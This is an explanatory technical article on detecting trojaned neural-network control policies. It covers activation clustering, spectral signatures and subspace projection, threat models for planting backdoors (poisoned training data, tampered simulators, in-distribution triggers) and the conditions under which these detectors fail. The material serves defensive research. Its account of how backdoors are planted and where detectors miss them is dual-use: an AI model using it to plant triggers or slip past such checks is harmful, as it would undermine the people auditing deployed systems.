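# Finding trojans in control policy networks from their hidden activations: activation clustering, spectral signatures and subspace projection

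## What is a trojaned control policy, and why look for it in the hidden layers?

A trojaned control policy is a neural network controller that works normally until a chosen pattern appears in its sensor readings, and then takes a harmful action. Thousands of numerical weights determine its behaviour, so nobody can find the harmful rule by reading source code, and ordinary testing will miss it if the pattern never comes up. Three families of methods search for such a rule in the geometry of the network's data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which come from work on image classifiers, examine the network's hidden neurons. Subspace projection, from work on reinforcement learning, compares new inputs with the directions in which normal ones vary. All three work only if triggered and normal inputs are separated somewhere in that data, and a small network with a continuous output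 may not keep them separate.

### A controller as a network

A control policy is a function that maps a system's current state to a control action. The state, or observation, is the vector of sensor readings that the policy receives at one time step. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a collection of simulated chemical plants for testing learned controllers, includes a simple example, a stirred tank in which chemical A turns into chemical B while water in a coil cools the mixture. The policy receives three numbers (the concentration of A, the temperature of the tank and the target concentration) and returns one, the temperature of the cooling water, between 295 and 302 kelvin. It does this 60 times in a 25-minute run.

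Between the three numbers and the one number lie the hidden layers. With two of them, the calculation for a state s is

h₁ = φ(W₁s + b₁)
h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂)
a = w·h₂ + c

Here W₁, W₂ and w hold the weights, b₁, b₂ and c are constant offsets, and φ is a simple curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, which the network applies to each entry separately. The entries of h₁ and h₂ are the activations, one per hidden neuron. The last hidden layer, h₂, is the penultimate layer, and the action a is a weighted sum of its activations. (During training many algorithms treat a as the centre of a bell curve and draw the action from it at random; in operation the controller can simply use the centre.)

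In reinforcement learning, the network acts in a simulated plant and receives a numerical reward after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm fits the network to a fixed dataset of states and the actions an expert took in them. An attacker who can alter that dataset can poison the policy directly.

Reinforcement learning gives attackers other ways to plant a trojan, because the learner generates its own data during training. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, point out that this data consists of state, action and reward triples rather than labelled samples. *TrojDRL* (2019), an early study of trojans in these agents, considers two attackers. The first is a contractor who trains the policy for a client and can change the states, actions and rewards that pass between the learner and its environment,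 but not the network's architecture or the training algorithm. The second tampers with the environment in which the client trains the policy, and controls only the states and rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, give the attacker even less control. Their attacker develops the simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards. The poisoned simulators still planted working backdoors, which carried over to a physical robot.

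### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when a trigger is present. "Trojan" means the same thing here. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a defence for reinforcement-learning agents, writes the definition as two policies inside one network:

π(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger is present, and π_win(s) otherwise.

It is easy to check whether a backdoor in an image classifier worked, because the label either matches the attacker's target or doesn't. A continuous action almost never matches a target exactly, so Ma and colleagues measure the distance between the policy's action and the attacker's target action, and Rathbun and colleagues take the largest error over the action's components. Both also require the policy to perform like a clean one whenever the trigger is absent. Some backdoors have no fixed target action. In *Backdoors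 in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot car with a backdoor that makes it drive to a red hazard instead of a green goal, and each of its movements on the way is ordinary driving.

The trigger is the input pattern or condition that switches the backdoor on, and a state that contains it is a triggered sample. The share of triggered samples in the training data is the poisoning rate, ε, which varies widely. *TrojDRL* needed 20,000 triggered states out of 80 million, or 0.025 per cent, to plant a backdoor in an agent that plays Atari games. Ashcraft and colleagues ran two poisoned environments for every eight clean ones when they trained agents to cross a small grid, so ε was near 20 per cent.

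Triggers also differ in how unusual they look. Rathbun and colleagues require that triggered states never coincide with normal ones. Such a trigger is easy to learn, but Ashcraft and colleagues argue that it may be hard to use, because it requires altering the signal between the sensor and the network. They prefer in-distribution triggers, made of values that are plausible in normal operation but almost never occur together. An attacker can set up such a trigger in the physical world.

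How often a trigger appears by accident depends on its design. In one of the grid tasks used by Ashcraft and colleagues, each wall square takes one of six colours at random. A trigger of three wall squares should therefore appear by accident in about one in 216 episodes, and a trigger of nine squares in about one in 10,077,696. For the robot car, the trigger is two blocks that hold fixed angles to the car. Ashcraft and colleagues concede that the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is less clear here. Two blocks can stand at those angles for a moment by chance, but they would hardly stay at them as the car moves, so the trigger is normal at any one time step and abnormal as a sequence. They count it as in-distribution because their network receives one time step at a time.

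Suppose a trojaned policy controls the reactor, and its trigger is a concentration of A and a temperature that are both near the top of their ranges. Either reading alone is unremarkable, but the two seldom occur together because a hot tank uses up A faster. When they do, the policy sets the cooling water to 302 kelvin, the warmest setting, even though the tank needs the coldest.

### The same action for a different reason

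An action of 302 kelvin is not suspicious in itself, because a clean policy would also output it for a tank that had grown too cold. A defender who looks only at actions, or at each sensor reading separately, therefore has little evidence of a trojan, which is why it makes sense to examine the policy's hidden layers.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain the idea with traffic signs. Their poisoned network labels a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. It labels real speed limit signs the same way, but "the reason why they receive this classification is different". The network identifies the real signs by the features of a speed limit sign, and the altered ones by the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer,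 and their plots of activations there formed two distinct clouds of points for both image and text data.

The equations above show why a controller could behave the same way. Two states lead to the same action whenever w·h₂ has the same value for both, which happens when their penultimate activations differ only in directions perpendicular to w. With 64 neurons and one output, there are 63 independent directions of this kind. The penultimate activations for the overheated tank and the cold tank can therefore be far apart and still produce 302 kelvin. They can also be identical, because the attacker's training targets the action, and a network whose earlier layer mapped both states to the same activations would satisfy it equally well.

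The methods need separation, which is the distance between triggered and clean activations relative to the spread of the clean ones. A gap of 2 units is easy to see if clean activations vary by 0.2, but not if they vary by 5. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) similarly require the means of the two groups to be far apart relative to their variance. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the raw pixels varied too much to meet this condition, but the network's learned representation met it. They argue that training a classifier amplifies whatever signal the trigger leaves, because the trigger predicts the attacker's label very reliably. This argument assumes that the network outputs class labels, so it does not directly apply to a policy that outputs a cooling-water temperature.

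The evidence is mixed even for image classifiers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10, leave clean and poisoned samples poorly separated. Tran and colleagues also used single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, among other triggers, but removed many and often all of the poisoned images. Both findings can hold if the trace lies along one particular direction. Tran and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily in the lengths of their activation vectors and in their positions along a random direction, and separated clearly only along the direction of greatest variation.

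Subspace projection similarly assumes that clean data varies mostly in a few directions, called the safe subspace, and that a trigger pushes a state out of that subspace.

### How controllers compare in size with image classifiers

Most learned controllers are tiny by the standards of current AI. Their size often comes from the defaults in common software libraries, which many users keep. For vector inputs, Stable-Baselines3's *Policy Networks* page lists two hidden layers, with 64 neurons each for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm), 256 each for the algorithm SAC, and 400 and 300 for TD3 and DDPG. Ray's RLlib library defaults to two layers of 256. Bloor and colleagues trained their reactor policies with the Stable-Baselines3 defaults, so their PPO policy has 4,481 weights and offsets in the path from sensors to action.

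Published controllers stay close to this range. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) used two layers of 256 neurons for a reactor with three state variables and one heat input. Their other plants, a pole balanced on a cart and a small quadrotor, have four and six state variables. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) needed three layers of 128 neurons when the network controlled the process alone, but only three layers of 16 when a conventional industrial control formula followed the network.

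| Network | Input | Hidden layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, Bloor and colleagues, PPO | 3 numbers | 2 layers of 64 | 1 temperature |
| Reactor, Schulte and colleagues | 3 numbers | 2 layers of 256 | 1 heat rate |
| Robot car, Ashcraft and colleagues | laser distance readings | 2 or 3 layers of 181 or 256 | continuous drive commands |
| Traffic signs, Chen and colleagues | 32 × 32 pixel image | variant of VGG, a deep image network | 5 classes |
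| Photographs, Tran and colleagues | 32 × 32 pixel colour image | 15 residual units, up to 64 filters per layer | 10 classes |

Image networks and controllers differ most in the size of their inputs. A 32 × 32 colour image holds 3,072 numbers, while the reactor's input has three. The hidden layers also differ in kind, because each filter in an image network produces a whole map of values. Chen and colleagues reduce the dimension of their activations before clustering because there can be hundreds of thousands of them, a problem that a controller with 64 penultimate neurons does not have.

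Even small control networks can learn backdoors. In the robot-car task, 239 of the 240 networks that Ashcraft and colleagues trained with a trigger learned the hidden behaviour. Among the 80 models they examined closely, poisoned networks reached the goal in 98 per cent of runs without the trigger and drove to the hazard in 98 per cent of runs with it. Clean networks drove to the hazard in 3 or 4 per cent of runs with the trigger.

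### What the defender has to work with

Which methods a defender can use depends on what the defender holds.

A company that trained its own policy on outside data may still have the data. It can feed every recorded state to the finished network, collect the penultimate activations and look for a small, unusual group among them. Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering, and Tran and colleagues designed spectral signatures, for this situation, in which the attacker corrupts part of the training set and the user does the training. Neither method needs a trusted dataset. Both suit imitation learning, where the training set is a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the equivalent is a log of every state the learner met, which a client who outsourced the training never receives. *TrojDRL* raises a further difficulty for a client who does have the log. A user with image data can delete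 the suspicious samples and train again, but a reinforcement learner that trains again returns to the same tampered environment, where it may collect new poisoned data. The log also contains no correct answers to retrain it on instead.

Someone who downloads a finished controller has only the weights and perhaps an environment they trust. Running the policy there gives clean rollouts, which are recorded runs that should contain no trigger. Recordings from a simulator of the kind Rathbun and colleagues describe would not be clean. In clean rollouts, ε is zero. The backdoor is still in the weights, but no state activates it, so the penultimate layer holds only one of the two populations that clustering and spectral methods expect, however far the triggered activations would have been from the clean ones.

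Worse, the methods still return a result when a defender has no triggered samples, but that result would reflect the plant's normal operation. Chen and colleagues use k-means, which divides points into a preset number of groups, and warn that it returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned. On the reactor, the split might fall between the minutes after a change of target and the steady running that follows. Spectral signatures rank samples along the direction of greatest variation, which every dataset has.

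Clean rollouts are enough for subspace projection, which uses them to estimate the safe subspace. The defender can also search for the trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats detection as a search for a sequence of adversary moves that makes the policy perform badly, and aims to use as few trial runs as possible. A successful search would supply the triggered samples that clustering lacks, but by then the defender would already know about the backdoor.

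In the remaining position, an operator watches the network while it runs. Triggered states do arrive here, but one at a time, so the operator has to judge each one immediately instead of sorting a finished collection. This requires a description of normal operation, built from earlier clean rollouts, and a threshold for departures from it. Subspace projection works here because the operator can compute the residual, the part of a state left over after projection onto the safe subspace, at every step. *TMT* (2026) applies the same principle to vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It learns two scores from trigger-free rollouts, sets their thresholds on held-out rollouts, and raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) monitors the distribution of actions instead of the activations,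 and leaves continuous actions to future work.

After an incident, the operator's log of the run now contains triggered states that clustering and spectral methods can look for, though there may be few of them. At one action every 25 seconds, a day of reactor operation produces 3,456 states, and a trigger that lasted ten steps would account for about 0.3 per cent of them.

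## How does activation clustering work, and how different must triggered samples be?

Activation clustering takes a complete training set that may contain poisoned samples and returns a list of samples to remove. Chen and colleagues designed it for classifiers, and it relies heavily on the class label that every training sample has.

### From training data to two clusters

The defender first trains the network on the whole untrusted dataset, so the network learns the backdoor too. The defender then feeds every training sample through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, detection improved when Chen and colleagues used this layer alone instead of including earlier ones.

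Next, the defender sorts the activations by class label and treats each class separately. This removes the large differences between classes, which would otherwise swamp the trace of a trigger. It also concentrates the poison. If a dataset has ten equal classes and an attacker adds triggered samples amounting to 1 per cent of it, all labelled as one class, they make up about 9 per cent of that class. (A controller's training data has no labels to sort by, so ε stays at 1 per cent.)

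Chen and colleagues then reduced each class's activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis (ICA), which finds components that are as statistically independent as possible. ICA worked better than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Six or fourteen components gave roughly the same results as ten.

The last step is k-means with k = 2. It looks for the division into clusters C₁ and C₂, with means μ₁ and μ₂, that minimises

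Σ‖a − μ₁‖² over C₁ + Σ‖a − μ₂‖² over C₂

where a is the reduced activation vector of one sample. The usual procedure starts from two trial centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes. The method is still in use: *SCRUB-FL* (2026) minimises the same sum in each class, and treats as suspicious every sample that either activation clustering or spectral signatures flags.

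### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

K-means splits a clean class into two clusters just as it splits a poisoned one, so the defender has to analyze the clusters to tell whether the class is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for this.

Exclusionary reclassification trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the excluded samples. The new network should still recognize genuine speed limit signs, because it was trained on other genuine ones. It should classify stop signs with stickers as stop signs, because its training data no longer includes such signs labeled as speed limit signs. Let l be the number of excluded samples that receive their recorded label, and p the number that receive the most common other label. The defender calls the cluster poisoned if l/p is below a threshold, normally 1. The drawback is having to train another network.

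Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes almost no computation. A clean class should split roughly evenly, while a poisoned class should split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The defender therefore assumes a maximum share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and flags any cluster below that share.

The silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how well two clusters describe the data. For sample i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other samples in its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. Then

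s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

A sample that lies an average of 2 units from its own cluster and 5 from the other scores 0.6. A sample that is equally far from both clusters scores 0, and one that is closer to the other cluster than to its own scores below 0. The split's score is the average over all samples. If this average is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, assuming that the attacker poisoned less than half of the class.

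IBM's open-source security library includes activation clustering, with tests of the clusters' relative size, distance from each other and cohesiveness (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018).

### The original results

In the first experiments, on MNIST with 10 per cent of each class poisoned, the clusters matched the true division between poisoned and clean samples with an F1 score of 99.96 per cent. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 15.8 per cent, so the network's training had clearly made the two groups easier to separate. The F1 score was 100 per cent on traffic signs with 15 or 33 per cent of the target class poisoned, and on film reviews with 10 per cent poisoned. Chen and colleagues did not test traffic signs below 15 per cent because they could not plant a working backdoor with 10 per cent or less.

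Chen and colleagues also tested whether varied classes would confuse the method. For example, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. k-means separated the poisoned samples from the genuine ones, with an F1 score of 99.68 per cent, rather than splitting the merged class by digit. They suggest that the network still has to distinguish genuine samples of the source class from the target class, so a poisoned sample keeps activations close to those of its source class. The network does not have to learn differences within a class. This explanation requires a source class and a target class, so it does not apply to a network that outputs a temperature.

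The three tests did not do equally well. Chen and colleagues compared them on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version:

| Test | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio, l/p | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9 to 29 per cent | 30 to 47 per cent |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Chen and colleagues recommend reclassification, which separated poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin. Cluster size separated them only narrowly. The silhouette scores overlapped, and the warning-sign class scored 0.09 with or without poison. Chen and colleagues still suggest a silhouette cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no trusted data for calibration.

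### The 35 per cent limit

Later users mostly chose the tests that need little computation. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35 per cent of its class, because without a limit the method would report a suspicious minority in every clean class. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of backdoors in malware classifiers, the code that Chen and colleagues released contains the same figure. A 35 per cent limit would have wrongly flagged two clean digit classes in their own data, which split 30 to 70.

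Tamang tested the limit on CIFAR-10 photographs and on small chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. The trigger was a small bright square in one corner. Tamang trained five networks at each poisoning rate and gave each sample a fused score. Half of this score depended on whether the clustering flagged the sample, and half on how high the sample ranked on the spectral score, which measures its position along the direction of greatest variation. The third column below follows from the poisoning rate and the original size of the target class.

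| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Share of target class | Triggered samples flagged by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

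In the last row the detector failed completely. Tamang confirmed that clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2 per cent of triggered test images. The size limit is the likely reason, because the attack had added 5,000 triggered images to a class of 5,000, so neither cluster needed to be a minority. However, Tamang did not check whether the suppressed split had separated the images correctly, and the limit does not explain why the spectral score fell almost to chance in the same runs. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the triggered images made up 33 per cent of the class, which was only just within the limit.

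Clustering also produced false positives on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. In five runs that differed only in random seed, it flagged 1,731 images in one, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three.

Fusion beat the spectral score alone on the X-rays, but Tamang does not claim that it beat clustering alone. In one X-ray run, clustering alone caught all 235 triggered images with no false alarms. Requiring the two methods to agree reduced the number caught to 145.

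### Silhouette cut-offs and false alarms

The silhouette cut-off has worked less well than the size limit. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested cut-offs from 0.10 to 0.15 on a German traffic-sign dataset with visible patch triggers. At 0.10, activation clustering flagged all the poisoned classes but also 59.5 per cent of the clean ones. At 0.15, it flagged only 3.3 per cent of the poisoned classes and 18.8 per cent of the clean ones. On 20 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a cut-off of 0.10 flagged 51 per cent of the poisoned classes and 38.4 per cent of the clean ones.

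The clusters separated poisoned samples from genuine ones better than these verdicts suggest. On the ImageNet classes with the same kind of trigger, activation clustering correctly flagged 80.3 per cent of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of the genuine ones. The decision test failed to use much of the information in the clusters.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* similarly reports scores close to the 0.10–0.15 range whether or not the model was poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied triggers that work on ordinary ImageNet models although nobody planted them. Sets with and without triggered samples had overlapping silhouette scores, and many clean sets scored higher than the triggered ones. These triggers exploit features the network learned from normal data, so this is a harder case than a planted backdoor.

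The silhouette score also depends on the number of dimensions, which makes a fixed cut-off unreliable. When k-means cuts a single round, normally distributed cloud in half, the score is roughly 0.06 in ten dimensions but above 0.5 in one. The score is lower in ten dimensions because the nine directions that the cut ignores add about the same distance to a(i) and b(i). A defender who applied the 0.10–0.15 rule to activations that vary mainly in one or two directions would therefore call almost everything poisoned.

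SigClust is a more principled statistical test, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013) refined in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*. It simulates many datasets from a single normal distribution with the same variances as the real data, splits each one with k-means, and checks whether the real data splits unusually well. This removes the arbitrary cut-off, but it only tests whether the data fit a single normal distribution, while the defender needs to know whether the class contains triggered samples. Huang and colleagues note that data from a uniform distribution may not count as one cluster, and a clean class with natural subgroups could also test as more than one.

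### How far away the triggered samples must be

All these tests work only if k-means has put the triggered samples in a cluster of their own. That depends on how many triggered samples there are and how far they lie from the rest.

Suppose a fraction ε of the samples is triggered and their mean lies a distance Δ from the clean mean. Splitting any dataset into parts with shares p and 1 − p, whose means are d apart, lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centre by p(1 − p)d². Isolating the triggered samples therefore lowers it by

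ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The rival is a cut straight through the middle of the clean samples. If they form a normal cloud with standard deviation σ along its widest direction, the mean of each half lies 0.80σ from the centre. The two means are 1.60σ apart, and the cut lowers the average squared distance by

¼ × (1.60σ)² = 2σ²/π ≈ 0.64σ²

Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, derive the same quantity. Since k-means takes whichever cut lowers the total more, it isolates the triggered samples only if

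Δ/σ > √(0.64 / (ε(1 − ε)))

| Triggered share, ε | Smallest Δ, in clean standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 15 |
| 1% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 33% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.6 |

When triggered samples make up 1 per cent of the data, they must be 8 standard deviations away, far beyond almost any clean sample. The share in the top row is about what a ten-step trigger would leave in a day's log of the stirred-tank reactor. *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering* (2026) proves that the required separation grows in proportion to the square root of the imbalance between the clusters. If the separation is smaller than that, the best k-means solution splits the large cluster. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes this tendency as the "uniform effect", in which k-means returns clusters of similar size even when the true groups are very unequal.

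The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions. The clean samples form one normal cloud, the triggered samples have the same spread along its widest direction, and the trigger shifts them at right angles to that direction. There is plenty of data, k-means finds the best division, and only two cuts are in competition. Each assumption can fail:

- Clean data may have natural subgroups. If it falls into two tight, equal groups along its widest direction, cutting between them removes nearly all of σ² instead of 64 per cent of it. The thresholds then rise to about 10 standard deviations at 1 per cent and 3.3 at 10 per cent.
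- Isolation may be messy. k-means draws its boundary halfway between the two centres. At 10 per cent and 2.7 standard deviations, if the clean cloud is as wide in the direction of the shift as anywhere else, about 9 per cent of the clean samples fall on the wrong side. That is nearly as many samples as the attacker planted.
- Rescaling changes the yardstick. ICA usually gives every component the same variance, so a wide clean direction loses its advantage. If one component captures the trigger's direction, the shift must account for more than 64 per cent of the variance there, which takes about 13 standard deviations at 1 per cent and 4.4 at 10 per cent. These are standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger's own direction, though, and that direction may be very narrow. This may be part of the reason why Chen and colleagues had more success with ICA.

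Clustering can miss even equal groups. A theorem by Chakravarti and colleagues implies that if two equal groups lie 2 standard deviations apart, and the data is more than about 1.62 times as wide in some other direction, the best cut splits the data along that other direction and does not separate the groups at all.

Published results fit the formula reasonably well. When Chen and colleagues clustered raw MNIST pixels, raising the poisoned share from 10 to 33 per cent lifted the F1 score from 15.8 to 86.4 per cent. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports a case with very little poison in the training data of models that process program code. The smallest k-means cluster held 5.96 per cent of the examples, more than ten times the poisoning rate. Only 0.3 per cent of that cluster was poisoned, so k-means had evidently divided the clean code.

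### Triggers that leave too little trace

A larger share of poisoned samples does not help detection if the trigger barely changes the activations. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that poisoned images are often not clearly separable from clean ones. It describes an alternative that fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class and uses a statistical criterion to choose the number of components. This method can fit a single component to a clean class, whereas k-means with k = 2 always splits the class in two. It still cannot separate poisoned samples from clean ones when their distributions overlap almost completely.

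"Hidden triggers" come close to that case. The attacker plants images that look like ordinary members of the target class, but whose activations are close to those of source images carrying the trigger. Wang and colleagues report that the activations of these planted images nevertheless blend with those of genuine target images. In their ImageNet tests, a silhouette cut-off of 0.11 detected 10 per cent of the poisoned classes, and one of 0.12 detected 5 per cent. Their own method, which weights the samples before clustering them, detected about 90 per cent. The activations of planted and genuine images therefore still differed enough to be useful for detection, but did not form two clearly separated clusters.

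Some poisoning has no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) examined training sets in which an attacker had replaced safe code with vulnerable code and left the descriptions unchanged. Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures could isolate the poisoned samples in any of the three models tested.

*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) tested activation clustering on a classifier of sensor readings, the case closest to a controller's input. Clean and triggered samples with the same target label did not form distinct clusters. However, the paper compressed the activations with t-SNE before applying k-means. t-SNE is designed for visualizing high-dimensional data and does not preserve distances, so it could have removed a real separation in the original activations.

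## How do spectral signatures work, and how large a shift do they need?

The spectral signatures method uses the same activations as activation clustering, one class at a time. It ranks the samples by how far out they lie along the direction in which the activations vary most, and removes the highest-ranked ones. Unlike in activation clustering, the defender has no clusters to judge, but has to decide in advance how many samples to remove.

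### Scoring samples along one direction

Tran and colleagues first subtract the class's mean activation from every sample's activation vector. They stack the results in a matrix M, with one row per sample and one column per neuron. Multiplying M by a vector v of length 1 gives each sample's position along the direction v. The top right-singular vector of M is the v that maximizes the sum of the squares of these positions, and the square root of that sum is the top singular value. The second right-singular vector maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are also called principal components.

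For example, a layer with two neurons might give four samples the centred activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their squared projections add up to 18 along the first axis, 2 along the second and 10 along the diagonal between them. The first axis gives the largest sum of any direction, so the top singular vector is (1, 0).

A sample with activation vector a, in a class with mean ā, receives the outlier score

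τ = ((a − ā)·v)²

The four samples above score 9, 9, 0 and 0. The defender then removes the top-scoring samples from every class, up to a share of 1.5ε, where ε is an upper limit on the poisoned share. The extra 0.5ε leaves room for clean samples that happen to score highly. The defender then trains a network from scratch on the remaining samples.

### Why a trigger can become the top direction

Nothing in this procedure mentions triggers. It works only if the triggered samples themselves cause the greatest variation.

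Suppose a share ε of the samples is triggered, and let Δ now be the vector from the clean mean to the triggered mean, with length |Δ|. The mean of all the samples lies a distance ε|Δ| from the clean mean and (1 − ε)|Δ| from the triggered mean. Each group varies around its own mean, as described by its covariance matrix Σ, which gives the variance in every direction. The offsets of the two group means add

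(1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ = ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

so the covariance of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_trig + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along the direction of the shift, and nothing at right angles to it.

Let the largest clean variance be 1, let the triggered samples have the same spread as the clean ones, and let the shift lie in a direction in which clean samples hardly vary. The shift becomes the top direction if ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² exceeds 1, or

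|Δ| > 1/√(ε(1 − ε))

This gives about 10 at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent and 3.3 at 10 per cent, against 8.0 and 2.7 for k-means.

In this idealised case, a small increase in the shift is enough to make detection work. With 1 per cent of samples triggered, a shift of 9 adds a variance of 0.80. The top direction is still the one in which clean samples vary most, so the triggered samples score no higher than the others, even though no clean sample lies near them. A shift of 11 adds 1.20, which turns the top direction towards the trigger. The triggered samples then score about 119 and the clean ones almost 0. The change is more gradual in real data, because a shift usually lies partly along directions in which clean samples also vary widely.

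Measurements by Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show the new direction appearing. They recorded the three largest singular values for two classes, before and after adding images with a trigger:

| Class | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and triggered aeroplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and triggered cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

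In both classes a new value appeared at the top, while the old first and second values moved down one place and hardly changed. The size of the shift, |Δ|, can be calculated from how far the class mean moved, which was 6.2 units for birds and 7.3 for cats. If the attacker added 500 images to the class's 5,000, the triggered share was 9.1 per cent and |Δ| was 11 times the movement of the mean. Measured in standard deviations of the clean data along the direction in which it varies most, the shift was 4.0 for birds and 5.6 for cats, both above the threshold of 3.5 for this share.

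### The sufficient condition

Becoming the top direction does not guarantee a clean ranking, because the two groups may still overlap along it. Tran and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. Clean and triggered samples are "ε-spectrally separable" if there is some distance t such that, along the top direction,

- fewer than a share ε of the clean samples lie further than t from the overall mean, and
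- fewer than a share ε of the triggered samples lie closer than t.

They prove that this holds if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

This version assumes unlimited data. For a finite dataset, the constant rises from 6 to 10 and the dataset must be large enough relative to the number of neurons. The guarantee then holds with probability at least 90 per cent. The table gives the smallest |Δ| in units of σ.

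| Triggered share, ε | Shift becomes the top direction | Sufficient condition | Sufficient condition, finite data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 18 | 45 | 58 |
| 1% | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.7 | 10 |

The sufficient condition asks for more than twice the shift, mainly because it has to cover data of any shape. The proof has two steps. The first shows that v must point largely along the shift. The variance along v is at least as large as the variance along Δ, since v is the top direction, and this gives

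(v·Δ)² ≥ |Δ|² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

Under the sufficient condition, v therefore captures at least two-thirds of the squared length of the shift. The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction ε of any distribution lies more than σ/√ε from its mean. When ε is 1 per cent, this distance is 10σ. The proof uses a 10σ margin for both the clean and the triggered samples, so their means must be at least 20σ apart along v. The means can be much closer if the samples are normally distributed, because only 1 per cent of such samples lie more than 2.6σ from their mean.

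The published proof also drops a factor of 1 − 2ε, which arises because the scores measure distance from the overall mean instead of the clean mean. This makes no difference to the result at ε = 1 per cent, but at ε = 10 per cent, restoring the factor raises the required shift from 7.7σ to 8.6σ.

Detection can succeed even when the sufficient condition is not met. When 9.1 per cent of images are triggered, the condition requires a shift of 8.1 standard deviations, but the bird and cat triggers produced shifts of only 4.0 and 5.6. Yet in the main experiments, with 500 triggered images, the method missed at most seven in either class.

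Spectral scores are measured from the overall mean, which moves towards the triggered samples as their share grows, so their scores fall relative to the clean ones. At 50 per cent, the mean lies halfway between the two groups, and squared distance from it does not separate them. This probably explains why the spectral score in Tamang's CIFAR-10 experiment fell almost to chance when triggered images made up half of the target class. Above 50 per cent, the clean samples would score higher.

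### The original image experiments

Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of source and target classes from CIFAR-10 and used a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. They added 250 or 500 triggered images to the 5,000 in the target class, which they call poisoning rates of 5 and 10 per cent. They took the activations from the second-to-last residual unit, one of the blocks that make up the network, because using this layer removed the most poisoned images on average. Many other late layers also worked.

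The method removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate on triggered test images was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data.

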